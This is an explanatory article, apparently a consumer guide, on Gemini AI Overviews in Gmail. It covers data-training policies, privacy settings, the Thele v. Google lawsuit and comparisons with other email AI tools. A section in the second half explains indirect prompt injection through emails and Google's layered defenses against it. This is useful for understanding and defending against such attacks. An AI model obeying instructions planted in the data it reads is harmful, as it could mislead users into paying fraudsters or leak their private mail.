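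Google also lists outside audits of its work and school services under several standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI systems. It has FedRAMP High authorization, which lets US federal agencies use a cloud service for sensitive unclassified data.

Audits of this kind check whether a company has suitable rules and controls and follows them. They make a careless leak less likely, but they aren't a search of Gemini's training data for stray emails. For personal accounts, Google says only that independent auditors check its practices against international standards. It doesn't name the standards, so it is hard to tell which of its promises to Ana anyone has audited.

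Organizations that don't want to rely on Google's promises can use client-side encryption. The customer holds the keys, and according to Google, neither its systems nor its staff can read the content. Gemini can't read it either, so an AI Overview could not include a price quoted in an encrypted email.

### The exception for Personal Intelligence

The ban on training has an exception for personal accounts. A feature called Personal Intelligence lets the Gemini app and Google Search draw on a person's Gmail and other Google data. Google handles mail shared this way under the terms of the Gemini app or Search and may use it to train and improve its models.

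Whether Google may train on Ana's data therefore depends on where she asks her question. If she types it into Gmail's search bar, Google's promise not to train on her emails applies. If she connects Gmail to the Gemini app and asks there, Google may use the data she shares for training, even though the email is the same and Gemini writes the answer in both cases. Google's wording doesn't specify how much of the connected mail it uses, and "may" doesn't mean that it trains on whole mailboxes.

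Barnes told Lichtenberg that connecting Personal Intelligence to the Gemini app is "totally opt-in". This exception doesn't apply to anyone who has never connected it. Work and school accounts can't use the feature.

A similar exception applies to screenshots and other "screen actions". If a user shares what is on their screen with the Gemini app while an email is open, the email goes to Gemini under the app's terms. This can happen even if the user has turned off the setting that lets other Google products use their mail.

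### The rumor of November 2025

In November 2025, reports spread that Google had begun using Gmail messages and attachments to train its AI unless users opted out. The security company Malwarebytes, one of the most cited sources, later added a correction to its article, *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”*.

*Can Google Actually Read Your Emails?* (Saltman, 2025), a post for the privacy software company Redact, traces Malwarebytes's mistake to confusing menus, vague wording and overlapping settings. Gmail had long scanned mail to sort it and make suggestions. Malwarebytes saw a newly worded prompt about this scanning and mistook it for permission to train AI on users' emails.

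The settings date from 2020, when Google announced controls for smart features in Manoharan's *New settings for smart features and personalization in Gmail*. Google later split the controls so that users could manage different groups of products separately.

However, Brinkmann (2025) points out in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default* that smart features had not included this kind of AI until Google added Gemini in 2025. People who had left the settings on to get flight times in their calendar could now find Gemini working on their mail as well. The correction about training didn't address objections to this.

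Google stated that smart features were off by default for users in the European Union, but Brinkmann found them on in one account, and Malwarebytes mentioned users whose settings were unexpectedly on. These reports are too few to show that Google ignored its own rule. Some people may have agreed years earlier and forgotten. An older Google help page, *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, describes a pop-up that asked users in Europe and Japan to choose.

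### How to turn AI Overviews off

Google now has three settings for smart features, and each works independently of the others. Inbox questions need two of them to be on.

| Setting | Examples of what the user loses by turning it off | Do inbox questions need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Sorting into Primary, Social and Promotions; Smart Compose; Smart Reply; cards for travel and packages | Yes |
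| Smart features in Google Workspace | Gemini's summaries, drafts and side panel; events from Gmail in Calendar; personalized search in Drive | Yes |
| Smart features in other Google products | Restaurant bookings in Maps; tickets and loyalty cards in Wallet; Personal Intelligence | No |

The examples come from Google's guide for administrators. Turning off either of the settings that inbox questions need will stop the answers, but the Workspace one is the better choice for most people because Gmail will still sort their mail into tabs. It is also the one that Google recommends for this purpose:

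1. Open Gmail on a computer, click Settings and then "See all settings".
2. In the "General" tab, scroll to "Google Workspace smart features".
3. Click "Manage Workspace smart feature settings".
4. Turn off "Smart features in Google Workspace" and click "Save".

Turning the setting off takes effect on every device where the user is signed in. Google then stops using the user's content to provide or improve the features the setting controls. The emails remain in Gmail, and the user can still search them by keyword.

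Someone who likes AI Overviews but worries about training can turn off only "Smart features in other Google products." This blocks Personal Intelligence, the main exception to Google's promise, but inbox questions still work. Sharing screenshots of emails with the Gemini app would still carry a training risk.

Ana's settings apply only to her own account, and she can't opt out for the people she writes to. Her messages to Reyes, the plumber, are also in Reyes's mailbox. If Reyes uses Gmail with smart features on, Gemini can summarize the same thread there, including everything Ana wrote.

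### Defaults and administrators

The settings are off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the UK, and on by default everywhere else. Defaults have a large effect because many people never open the settings page. In the United States, the features can process a user's mail even if the user has never changed the settings or specifically agreed to it.

In the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where the settings are off by default, Google also has to name a legal basis for handling the data. It relies on consent to provide smart features, but on "legitimate interests" to improve them, which doesn't require separate consent. A free user in Madrid who turns on smart features to get thread summaries therefore also allows Google to use their mail to improve those features. The help page offers no way to accept the first use and refuse the second.

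Administrators of work and school accounts can choose the default for their organization, and the change can take up to 24 hours. Employees can override that default in their own settings. Administrators have firmer control over Gemini itself, because they can disable its features in Gmail for everyone.

They can also stop Workspace Intelligence from searching Gmail. That would probably stop Gemini from answering questions about the inbox, but not necessarily from summarizing threads, since Google says Gemini can still work on something the user has open. An organization that wants neither feature can disable Gemini in Gmail instead.

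If an organization keeps Workspace Intelligence on, Google limits it to content that the employee using it already has permission to see, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026). An inbox question therefore shouldn't bring up a colleague's private emails, though it may turn up an old message that the employee had forgotten they could read.

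### Is the choice all or nothing?

Brinkmann complains that turning Gemini off also turns off other features. A person may want flight times from Gmail to appear in Calendar, as they did before Gemini arrived, without letting a language model summarize their mail. The same Workspace setting controls both, so they can't turn off one without the other. They also can't turn off the automatic thread summaries and keep the Gemini side panel, which works only when they ask it something.

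Google doesn't appear to have answered this objection directly. It came closest when it announced the split settings and advertised "more granular user controls". The split does help, because a user can refuse Gemini and keep the inbox tabs and Smart Compose, or keep Gemini in Gmail and refuse to share mail with Maps and Wallet.

"All or nothing" exaggerates how smart features work as a whole, but it accurately describes the setting that matters most here. Google already lets administrators disable Gemini in Gmail separately, which suggests that personal users lack a similar switch for reasons that are not mainly technical.

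Users can add a search operator to prevent an AI Overview from appearing above a set of results, and they can collapse a thread summary to hide it. Neither step withdraws permission to process the mail.

### Thele v. Google

The lawsuit began on 11 November 2025, two months before Google launched AI Overviews in Gmail. It concerns Google's decision to turn on Gemini by default, not the quality or design of the AI Overviews. ClassAction.org summarizes the 21-page complaint in *Google Hit with Data Privacy Lawsuit After ‘Secretly’ Turning On Gemini AI*.

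The plaintiff, an Illinois consumer named Thele, alleged that users could previously choose whether to turn on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet. According to the complaint, Google secretly turned it on for everyone on or about 10 October 2025 and left users to find the setting to turn it off. Thele sought to represent everyone in the United States whose private messages Gemini had tracked since the change.

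The complaint accused Google of exploiting "literally every email and attachment" in users' accounts. It listed what Gemini could have learned from them, including people's finances, medical care, religion, politics and eating habits. Google has denied any wrongdoing.

The claims relied on several laws, including the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, which bans secretly wiretapping or recording confidential communications without the consent of everyone involved (Insurance Journal, 2025). The need for everyone's consent could matter a great deal for email, because even if Ana agreed to let Gemini read a thread, Reyes might not have. Other claims included those under California's law against unauthorized access to computer data and the federal Stored Communications Act, which restricts access to messages held by service providers.

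Google asked the court to dismiss the case on 21 January 2026. According to Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*, it argued that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that anyone had accessed their data or that they were harmed. By the time of the ruling there were two plaintiffs.

Judge Noel Wise, of the federal court in San Jose, California, agreed with Google on 7 July. The decision was based on standing, the rule that a person can sue in a US federal court only over a concrete injury of their own. The plaintiffs had described in general terms what Gemini could do with their accounts, but not what it had done. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes the judge's examples of missing evidence: the plaintiffs hadn't noticed Gemini using their data through targeted ads, personalized suggestions or other changes in their services.

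The plaintiffs also wanted an injunction, a court order to make Google stop, which required them to show a real or immediate threat of future harm. Wise found no such threat, partly because they could remove the risk by turning the feature off. Wen describes this in a 2026 post on the law-firm blog Inside Class Actions, and expects the wider principle that plaintiffs have to allege what a tool actually did to matter in other AI privacy cases. The firm defends technology companies in such cases, but its account of the ruling agrees with the press reports.

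The principle puts users in a difficult position because processing happens on Google's servers and usually leaves nothing for them to see, so a person whose mail Gemini had read might be unable to prove it. AI Overviews could make this easier, since a summary the user never asked for would be direct evidence that Gemini had processed the emails in that thread. A court might still not count that as an injury.

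Because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the judge did not decide whether Google's default was lawful, whether leaving a setting on amounts to consent, or whether Gemini's processing counts as wiretapping under the California law. The judge also did not rule out that Gemini had read users' emails.

MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) reported that the dismissal also left the plaintiffs free to try again, and Wise gave them 21 days to amend the complaint. On 18 August, MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported that they had filed a new version. The plaintiffs again accuse Google of secretly letting Gemini scan emails, messages and video chats, and claim that the company presented the feature as opt-in while turning it on by default. No ruling on the amended complaint appears to have been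 published by early December 2026.

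## Can someone else's email distort the answer?

Yes, because anyone who knows a Gmail address can send mail to it, so strangers can supply some of the material Gemini uses. An answer can be wrong because a sender made a mistake, lied, or included instructions aimed at Gemini.

Google has described its defenses against dishonest senders in some detail, but it hasn't published how often attacks on AI Overviews in Gmail succeed. An AI Overview can't send or delete mail, which limits the damage, but a distorted one can still lead a user to pay the wrong person.

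### Mistaken and outdated emails

Suppose Ben had emailed Ana in June 2025, from memory, that the plumber quoted about 5,000 dollars for the bathroom, when the agreed total was 4,550 dollars. If Ana later asked Gmail what the plumber quoted for the bathroom, Ben's email would match her words better than any of Reyes's emails, so Gemini might answer 5,000 dollars and cite Ben.

Gmail selects emails by relevance, and Google doesn't mention any check on whether the sender would know the answer. Google advertises that an AI Overview can combine information from several emails, but it hasn't explained what Gemini does when emails conflict. If Gemini received both Ben's figure and the plumber's, a good answer would give both and say who wrote each.

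An email can also go out of date, for example when a landlord changes banks. Security filters aren't meant to remove outdated emails. To look for a newer email, the user can switch the ordinary search results from "Most relevant" to "Most recent", according to Google's *Search in Gmail*.

### Deceptive emails

Google suggests using Gmail to find outstanding invoices from vendors, and fake invoices are a common fraud. Suppose a stranger emails Ana a bill for a 1,200-dollar deposit in the name of her plumber, Reyes, but with the stranger's own bank details. When Ana asks Gmail what she still has to pay, the AI Overview would list the fake bill as money she owes, along with the electricity bill and the tiler's invoice.

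If Ana had opened the email first, she might have noticed an unfamiliar address, a badly copied logo or an odd demand to act quickly. A summary leaves out most of these signs but keeps the amount and the due date, written in the same neat prose as the genuine bills. Gmail also shows warnings on some messages, which Google advises users to heed, but its help pages don't specify whether an AI Overview repeats those warnings.

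Opening the cited email lets Ana see the warning signs that the answer left out. The email will still support the answer, because the fake bill really is for 1,200 dollars, so she also needs to compare the sender's address and the bank details with an earlier email from Reyes. If the fraudster has broken into Reyes's real account, even the address will be right, and the safest check is to call Reyes on a number she already has.

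If Gemini received the fake bill along with the real emails from Reyes, it could in principle point out that the address or the bank details had changed. Google doesn't claim that AI Overviews do this.

### Instructions aimed at Gemini

Prompt injection is text that someone places in an email or a web page to steer the AI model that reads it. Unlike a fake invoice, which targets Ana, a prompt injection targets Gemini, and Ana may never notice it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) calls this version "indirect" because the attacker puts the instructions in an email, a document or a calendar invitation instead of typing them into Gemini.

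Someone else's email can distort the answer because the language model receives the user's question and the emails together, as one stretch of text. The model should answer the question and treat the emails only as information, but both are written in ordinary sentences. According to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), models sometimes struggle to distinguish a user's real instructions from commands in the data they retrieve.

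Security researchers have shown that prompt injection can affect email assistants, and Google rewards outsiders who report new attacks on its products. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes the problem as one Google can't simply solve and move on from.

Gavish, who works on Google's security team for generative AI, adds that an attack may not need any input from the user. That matters for thread summaries because Gmail writes some of them automatically. When a user asks a question about their inbox, a malicious email can affect the answer only if the search selects it.

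### Google's defenses

Google uses several defenses, so that one may catch what another misses. The first is Gmail's ordinary filters, which work before anyone asks a question. In June 2025, Google reported that they automatically block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. At that rate, up to 1,000 of every million such emails could still get through, and those are probably among the more convincing ones.

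A standard Gmail search leaves out the Spam and Trash folders by default. AI Overviews very probably leave out Spam too, since Google says it doesn't pass identified spam to Gemini in Workspace. If the filter mistakenly sends a genuine invoice to Spam, a list of outstanding invoices will probably omit it.

Next, classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories) check the emails for malicious instructions before Gemini uses them. If all the emails look suspicious, Gemini gives no answer. If only some do, it leaves those out and answers from the rest. Google tells administrators that users then see the notice "Some content was excluded for security reasons", so they can tell that the answer may be incomplete. Google doesn't say whether users can see which emails were left out, but it asks them to send feedback if they think Gemini made a mistake.

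Google also surrounds the emails with instructions telling Gemini to do what the user asked and ignore any commands in the emails.

Google DeepMind also trained Gemini itself to ignore planted instructions and carry out the user's original request. It built an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini in realistic ways, then trained Gemini on the attacks that worked.

After Gemini writes an answer, Google checks the links in it with Safe Browsing, its service for detecting dangerous websites, and replaces any bad link with the words "suspicious link removed". It also doesn't display images from outside addresses, to help prevent leaks of private data. But if a fraudster got a false phone number or bank account into an answer, it would remain because it isn't a link.

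The last defenses involve the user. Gemini requires the user's confirmation before some risky actions. In Google's example, someone tells the Gemini app to delete all of Saturday's events, and the app lists the three it found and waits for approval. When Google stops an attack, it can also show the user a notice with a link to more information.

### Do the defenses cover AI Overviews?

| Defense | Where Google says it applies | Result in Google's security posts |
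|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing filters | Gmail | More than 99.9% blocked |
| Detection of malicious instructions | Gemini's use of Workspace data, including email summaries | None |
| Reminders to ignore commands | Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace | None |
| Training of the model | Gemini 2.5 and later | Attacks succeed less often |
| Removal of suspicious links | Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, including thread summaries | None |
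| User confirmation | Certain risky actions | None |

Google's descriptions of these defenses don't mention AI Overviews in Gmail. The June 2025 post predates the feature, and Gavish's April 2026 post refers only to Gmail in general. On the help page for inbox questions, Google says the same security commitments apply as in the rest of Gmail, but doesn't list them.

The defenses very probably apply to AI Overviews too. Google says the classifiers work when users query Workspace data with Gemini, and a question about an inbox fits that description. Google's example of a removed link is in a Gmail thread summary, although an earlier version of the feature produced that summary.

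Gavish says Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated systems, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variations on them. It simulates these attacks against Gmail, Docs and other apps, once with a defense on and once with it off. These tests would give Google the attacks' success rate with and without the defense, but Gavish reports only that training Gemini has reduced the rate.

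When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said the model was more resistant to prompt injection (Aryan, 2025, *Google launches Gemini 3, says new AI model grasps nuance, context better*). The Stack's *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform* quotes Google on the defenses around the model, but they were the same ones described in the June post.

Even if Google published a rate, its meaning would depend on which attacks were tested. Google DeepMind found that some defenses worked well against fixed attacks but much less well against attacks that adapted to them. It concluded that testing only against fixed attacks gives "a false sense of security". It also cautioned that even after training, "no model is completely immune".

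### Why an answer does less harm than an action

A successful prompt injection against an assistant that can send and delete mail might make it forward private emails to a stranger or erase them before the user noticed. An AI Overview only produces text, so Ana's emails would stay in her mailbox, and she could question the answer before acting on it.

Google adds protections where AI can act. For Studio, its Workspace tool for automating tasks with AI agents, it lists identity isolation, administrator controls, user confirmation and protections that work while the agent is running. User confirmation offers little protection in an AI Overview, because there is usually no action to confirm. The closest thing to an action is the reminder button in some thread summaries. A malicious email might lead Gemini to suggest a reminder for a false deadline, but Ana would have to accept it.

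The remaining harm comes from Ana relying on the answer. She could pay a fraudster, call a false number or miss a bill the answer left out. She may also trust the answer more than she would the email, because the answer appears at the top of Gmail in Google's design rather than under a stranger's name.

This makes a fake invoice at least as serious a problem for AI Overviews as prompt injection. Both can show Ana a debt she doesn't owe, but the fake invoice works even if Gemini summarizes it faithfully. Most of Google's later defenses look for planted instructions or dangerous links, and a fake invoice needs neither, so if it gets past the spam and phishing filters, Ana's main remaining protection is her own suspicion.

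### Companies that write for Gemini

Honest businesses also have a reason to care how Gemini reads the emails they send. If a customer asks Gmail which clothing discounts they have, a shop whose offer is left out may lose a sale.

*AI Overviews in Gmail Search* (LeClair, 2026) advises companies to write clear subject lines instead of clever ones and to use the words that customers are likely to use in a question. It also advises them to put important details in text, not only in pictures, and to add written descriptions to images. LeClair works in product marketing at Movable Ink, which sells technology for marketing emails.

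The post shows only what a vendor recommends. LeClair doesn't report how many companies have changed their emails, or any test in which a reworded email appeared in more answers.

LeClair also claims that Gemini reads an email's subject line first, then the preview text, the body and the attachments, and reads the words inside images only if those don't provide enough information. LeClair gives no source for this order. The post lists PDFs and audio files among the things Gemini can read, but Google hasn't confirmed this for AI Overviews.

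Some of the advice is sensible regardless of how Gemini works. A price is easier for any search to find in text than in a picture, and text also helps people who use screen readers. If an airline puts the confirmation number in a clearly labeled line of text, Gemini is more likely to get it right.

But a shop can use the same methods to get its newsletter into answers where it doesn't belong. The home-improvement newsletter outranked the plumber's estimate in a keyword search by chance, but a marketer could choose the matching words on purpose. A shop could also describe an ordinary price as its best offer of the year, and Gemini might repeat that to a customer who asks Gmail for the best discount.

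## How does it differ from other ways of asking an AI about email?

Gmail's search bar is one of at least six places where Google's customers can ask Gemini about their email. It works best for a quick question whose answer is in the mailbox. Another tool may be better if the answer depends on a calendar or a file, if the user wants to ask follow-up questions, or if they can't type.

The table compares the main options, along with AI Inbox, which picks out information without being asked.

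| Tool | Where the user asks | Data searched | Follow-up questions | Sources shown | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail search bar | Types in Gmail | Email | None described | Links to emails | Paid plans, with Gmail in English; not personal accounts in Europe, Switzerland, the UK or Japan |
| Gemini side panel | Types beside the inbox | Email, Drive, the main calendar, and the web on request | Yes | Not described | Eligible Workspace plans worldwide, in 29 languages; US subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra may have lost it |
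| AI Inbox | Doesn't ask | Mail in the Primary tab, with some information from other apps | No | Links to emails and chats | Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra, and eligible Workspace plans; US English only |
| Gmail Live | Speaks in the Gmail app | Email | Yes | A card showing the source email | Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra, and eligible Workspace plans; US English only |
| Ask Gemini in Drive | Types in Google Drive | Drive, Gmail, other Workspace apps and the web | Yes | Users can choose the sources; links not described | Google AI Pro and Ultra, and Workspace plans from Business Standard up |
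| Gemini app with Personal Intelligence | Types or speaks in the Gemini app | Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, if connected | Yes | Gemini tries to refer to or explain the information it used | Personal accounts; a US beta in January 2026, with more countries planned |

"Not described" means that Google's announcements and help pages on the tool don't mention the feature, so it may still exist.

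### The side panel came first

Google put a Gemini chat window beside the inbox in June 2024, about 18 months before it launched AI Overviews in Gmail. Google's *Gemini in the side panel of Gmail is rolling out now* (2024) listed finding specific information in old emails as a use for the chat window. Two months later, Google's *Gmail Q&A* (2024) announced a version for Android phones. Its sample questions included requests for a purchase order number and for the cost of the company's last marketing event. Users needed a paid Gemini add-on for Workspace or the consumer plan Google One AI Premium.

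The search bar is more convenient, but the side panel can also search Drive files and the user's main calendar, and it can create calendar events.

The day after the January launch, 9to5Google reported that the side panel was going away for Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. In August, Google was still warning these subscribers that they might no longer see the panel. Other Gmail features took over most of what it did, but the search bar isn't a full replacement, because nothing in Google's documentation suggests that it can check a calendar or open a file.

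Businesses have kept the side panel, which is especially useful to employees who don't work in English. Google lists 29 languages for it, including Portuguese, so an employee in São Paulo can ask about an invoice in Portuguese. Asking in the search bar requires Gmail to be set to English.

Some work accounts also have Ask Gemini in Google Chat, which can search Gmail, Drive and Calendar. Google began adding it on 26 August, according to Collab365's *Google moves Gemini into Chat and retires the side panel*. Ask Gemini replaces the side panel in Chat but not the one in Gmail.

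### Asking about a trip

Suppose Ana has a Google AI Pro plan in the United States and is about to fly to New York with Ben. The details of the trip are in five places:

- An email from the airline gives a departure time of 9:10.
- A later email moves the flight to 11:40.
- The hotel's confirmation is in an email that Ana has archived.
- A dinner reservation is only in Ana's Google Calendar.
- Ben's plan for the weekend is a document in Google Drive.

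Google suggests almost exactly this question for the search bar: "What are the details of my upcoming trip to New York?" If the search works, Gemini receives all three emails and answers with the new flight time and the hotel. It will probably leave out the dinner and Ben's plan, because neither is in an email.

Ana might then want to know whether the hotel includes breakfast. Google's help page doesn't describe a way to ask a follow-up question, so she would probably have to search again and name the hotel. In Google's web search, people could already ask a follow-up question directly from an AI Overview in January, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in January* (2026).

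If Ana still has the side panel, it can reach all five sources, but she may need more than one request because Google gives separate examples for email, files and events. Starting a request with "@Calendar" directs Gemini to the calendar. According to the same help page, refreshing the browser or reopening Gmail erases the conversation, although Google has since described a saved history for work accounts.

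The search bar is still the better choice if Ana is at her computer and only wants the flight time. It needs no setup, and the ordinary search results appear below the answer. If the AI Overview wrongly gives 9:10, Ana may notice the airline's second email there. A chat window that shows only an answer makes such a mistake harder to catch.

### Asking aloud

With Gmail Live, Ana can tap an icon in the Gmail app's search bar and speak instead of typing, which may be easier while she is carrying a suitcase through an airport. In June, the test version's suggested prompts included "What are my upcoming travel dates?" (Li, 2026, *Gmail Live now in testing on Android and iOS*). Gmail Live reads its answer aloud and also shows it on the screen.

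Ana can ask when the flight leaves and follow up with "Where are we staying?" According to Android Authority, users can interrupt an answer or change the subject without starting over, and a transcript links to the relevant emails. In October, Google added a card showing the source email to every turn of the conversation, according to Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* (2026). But someone walking or driving is unlikely to look at the card, so people may check spoken answers less than written ones.

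In *Use your voice to get more done in Gmail, Docs, and Keep*, Kim (2026), a vice president at Google Workspace, suggests asking Gmail Live for a flight's gate number. Airlines often assign or change gates late. Kim describes Gmail Live as scanning the inbox and doesn't mention live airport data, so Gmail Live could give Ana the gate from an old email. The departure board and the airline's app are safer sources.

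Gmail Live is also limited to US English, and Mehta reported in October that it didn't yet work on Android tablets. A long itinerary is easier to read than to hear, so Ana might prefer the search bar for an overview of the whole trip.

### AI Inbox doesn't wait for a question

AI Inbox could show Ana the trip before she asks about it. It has one section for suggested tasks and another for topics to catch up on. Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* gives upcoming travel as an example of a topic. Users can open the emails behind each item.

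AI Inbox covers less of the mailbox than a search does. It leaves out archived messages, so it would miss Ana's hotel booking. It also doesn't support attachments, and it ignores mail outside the Primary tab, so it would miss the airline's emails if Gmail had sorted them into another tab. After a user turns on smart features, the first tasks and topics can take up to seven days to appear.

Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026) describes a few weeks of use by a writer whose inboxes held more than 100,000 emails. AI Inbox found a warning about unauthorized parking in a message whose subject line only announced a new post on a community forum. The writer might otherwise have ignored the message, and a search would not have helped because the writer didn't know there was anything to look for.

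But the lists were sometimes nearly empty. When the writer and their partner received the same email, AI Inbox sometimes highlighted it for only one of them. The review doesn't say how often this happened, and differences between the two accounts might explain it. Still, the writer's advice to treat AI Inbox as a safety net seems right. If AI Inbox doesn't show the trip, Ana shouldn't conclude that nothing about it has changed.

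### Working with email and files together

The change to Ana's flight may affect Ben's plan for the first afternoon. Ask Gemini in Drive is the tool for checking this, because it means comparing an email with a document.

Ask Gemini in Drive is a full-screen chat in Google Drive for long conversations about files and folders the user chooses. Google made it generally available in April, and Google's *Gmail as a source in Ask Gemini in Drive now generally available* (2026) announced in June that users could also add Gmail threads. Ana could add the airline's thread and Ben's document, then ask which parts of the plan no longer work.

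When Ana chooses the sources herself, which she can't do in the search bar, she knows what Gemini has been given. But choosing them takes longer, and she has to know which threads matter. If she forgets to add the email about the new flight time, Gemini may compare Ben's plan with the wrong time.

Ask Gemini in Drive may also be able to find the emails itself. Dent (2026), in *You can now use Ask Gemini in Drive*, reported that subscribers could have Gemini go through their mail. Google's June announcement describes only adding threads, but its April announcement, *Ask Gemini in Drive now generally available* (2026), said the tool could find information across Workspace apps and the web.

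Google saves these conversations, so Ana can return to the same one while she plans the trip. An old answer could be out of date, so if the airline moves the flight again, she should ask Gemini again instead of relying on it.

### The Gemini app

Personal Intelligence lets the Gemini app use a person's Gmail together with Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Users have to opt in and can choose which of these to connect. Google also offers it in AI Mode, the conversational part of its web search, and advertises personalized shopping and travel recommendations there.

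This is more useful for deciding what to do in New York than for checking what Ana has already booked. Her photos and past searches might help Gemini suggest a museum, but they can't provide a better source for her flight time than the airline's email. If she only needs that time, using the search bar also avoids sharing her mail under the Gemini app's terms, which may allow Google to train AI on her mail.

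### Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook

For businesses, the most obvious rival is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works in Outlook and Microsoft's other office apps. It can answer questions from the email, calendar, Teams chats and files that the user has permission to see. This makes Copilot more like Gmail's side panel than its search bar. If the details of Ana's trip were in Microsoft's apps, Copilot could in principle combine the flight, the dinner and Ben's plan.

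Copilot's answers can link to the items they draw on. Its summaries of email threads can also have numbered citations that open the message behind a particular point, which saves some searching in a long thread.

Microsoft began selling the assistant to large companies in November 2023 for $30 per user per month, on top of a Microsoft 365 plan. That 2023 price is only a rough guide to what a company would pay today. Google includes inbox questions in its Workspace business plans, starting with Business Starter.

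A wider choice of data and more precise citations don't make Copilot's answers more accurate. To compare accuracy fairly, a tester would need to load the same mailbox into Gmail and Outlook, ask both the same questions, and record wrong answers and missed emails separately. The Enron emails and their test questions would be a good starting point.
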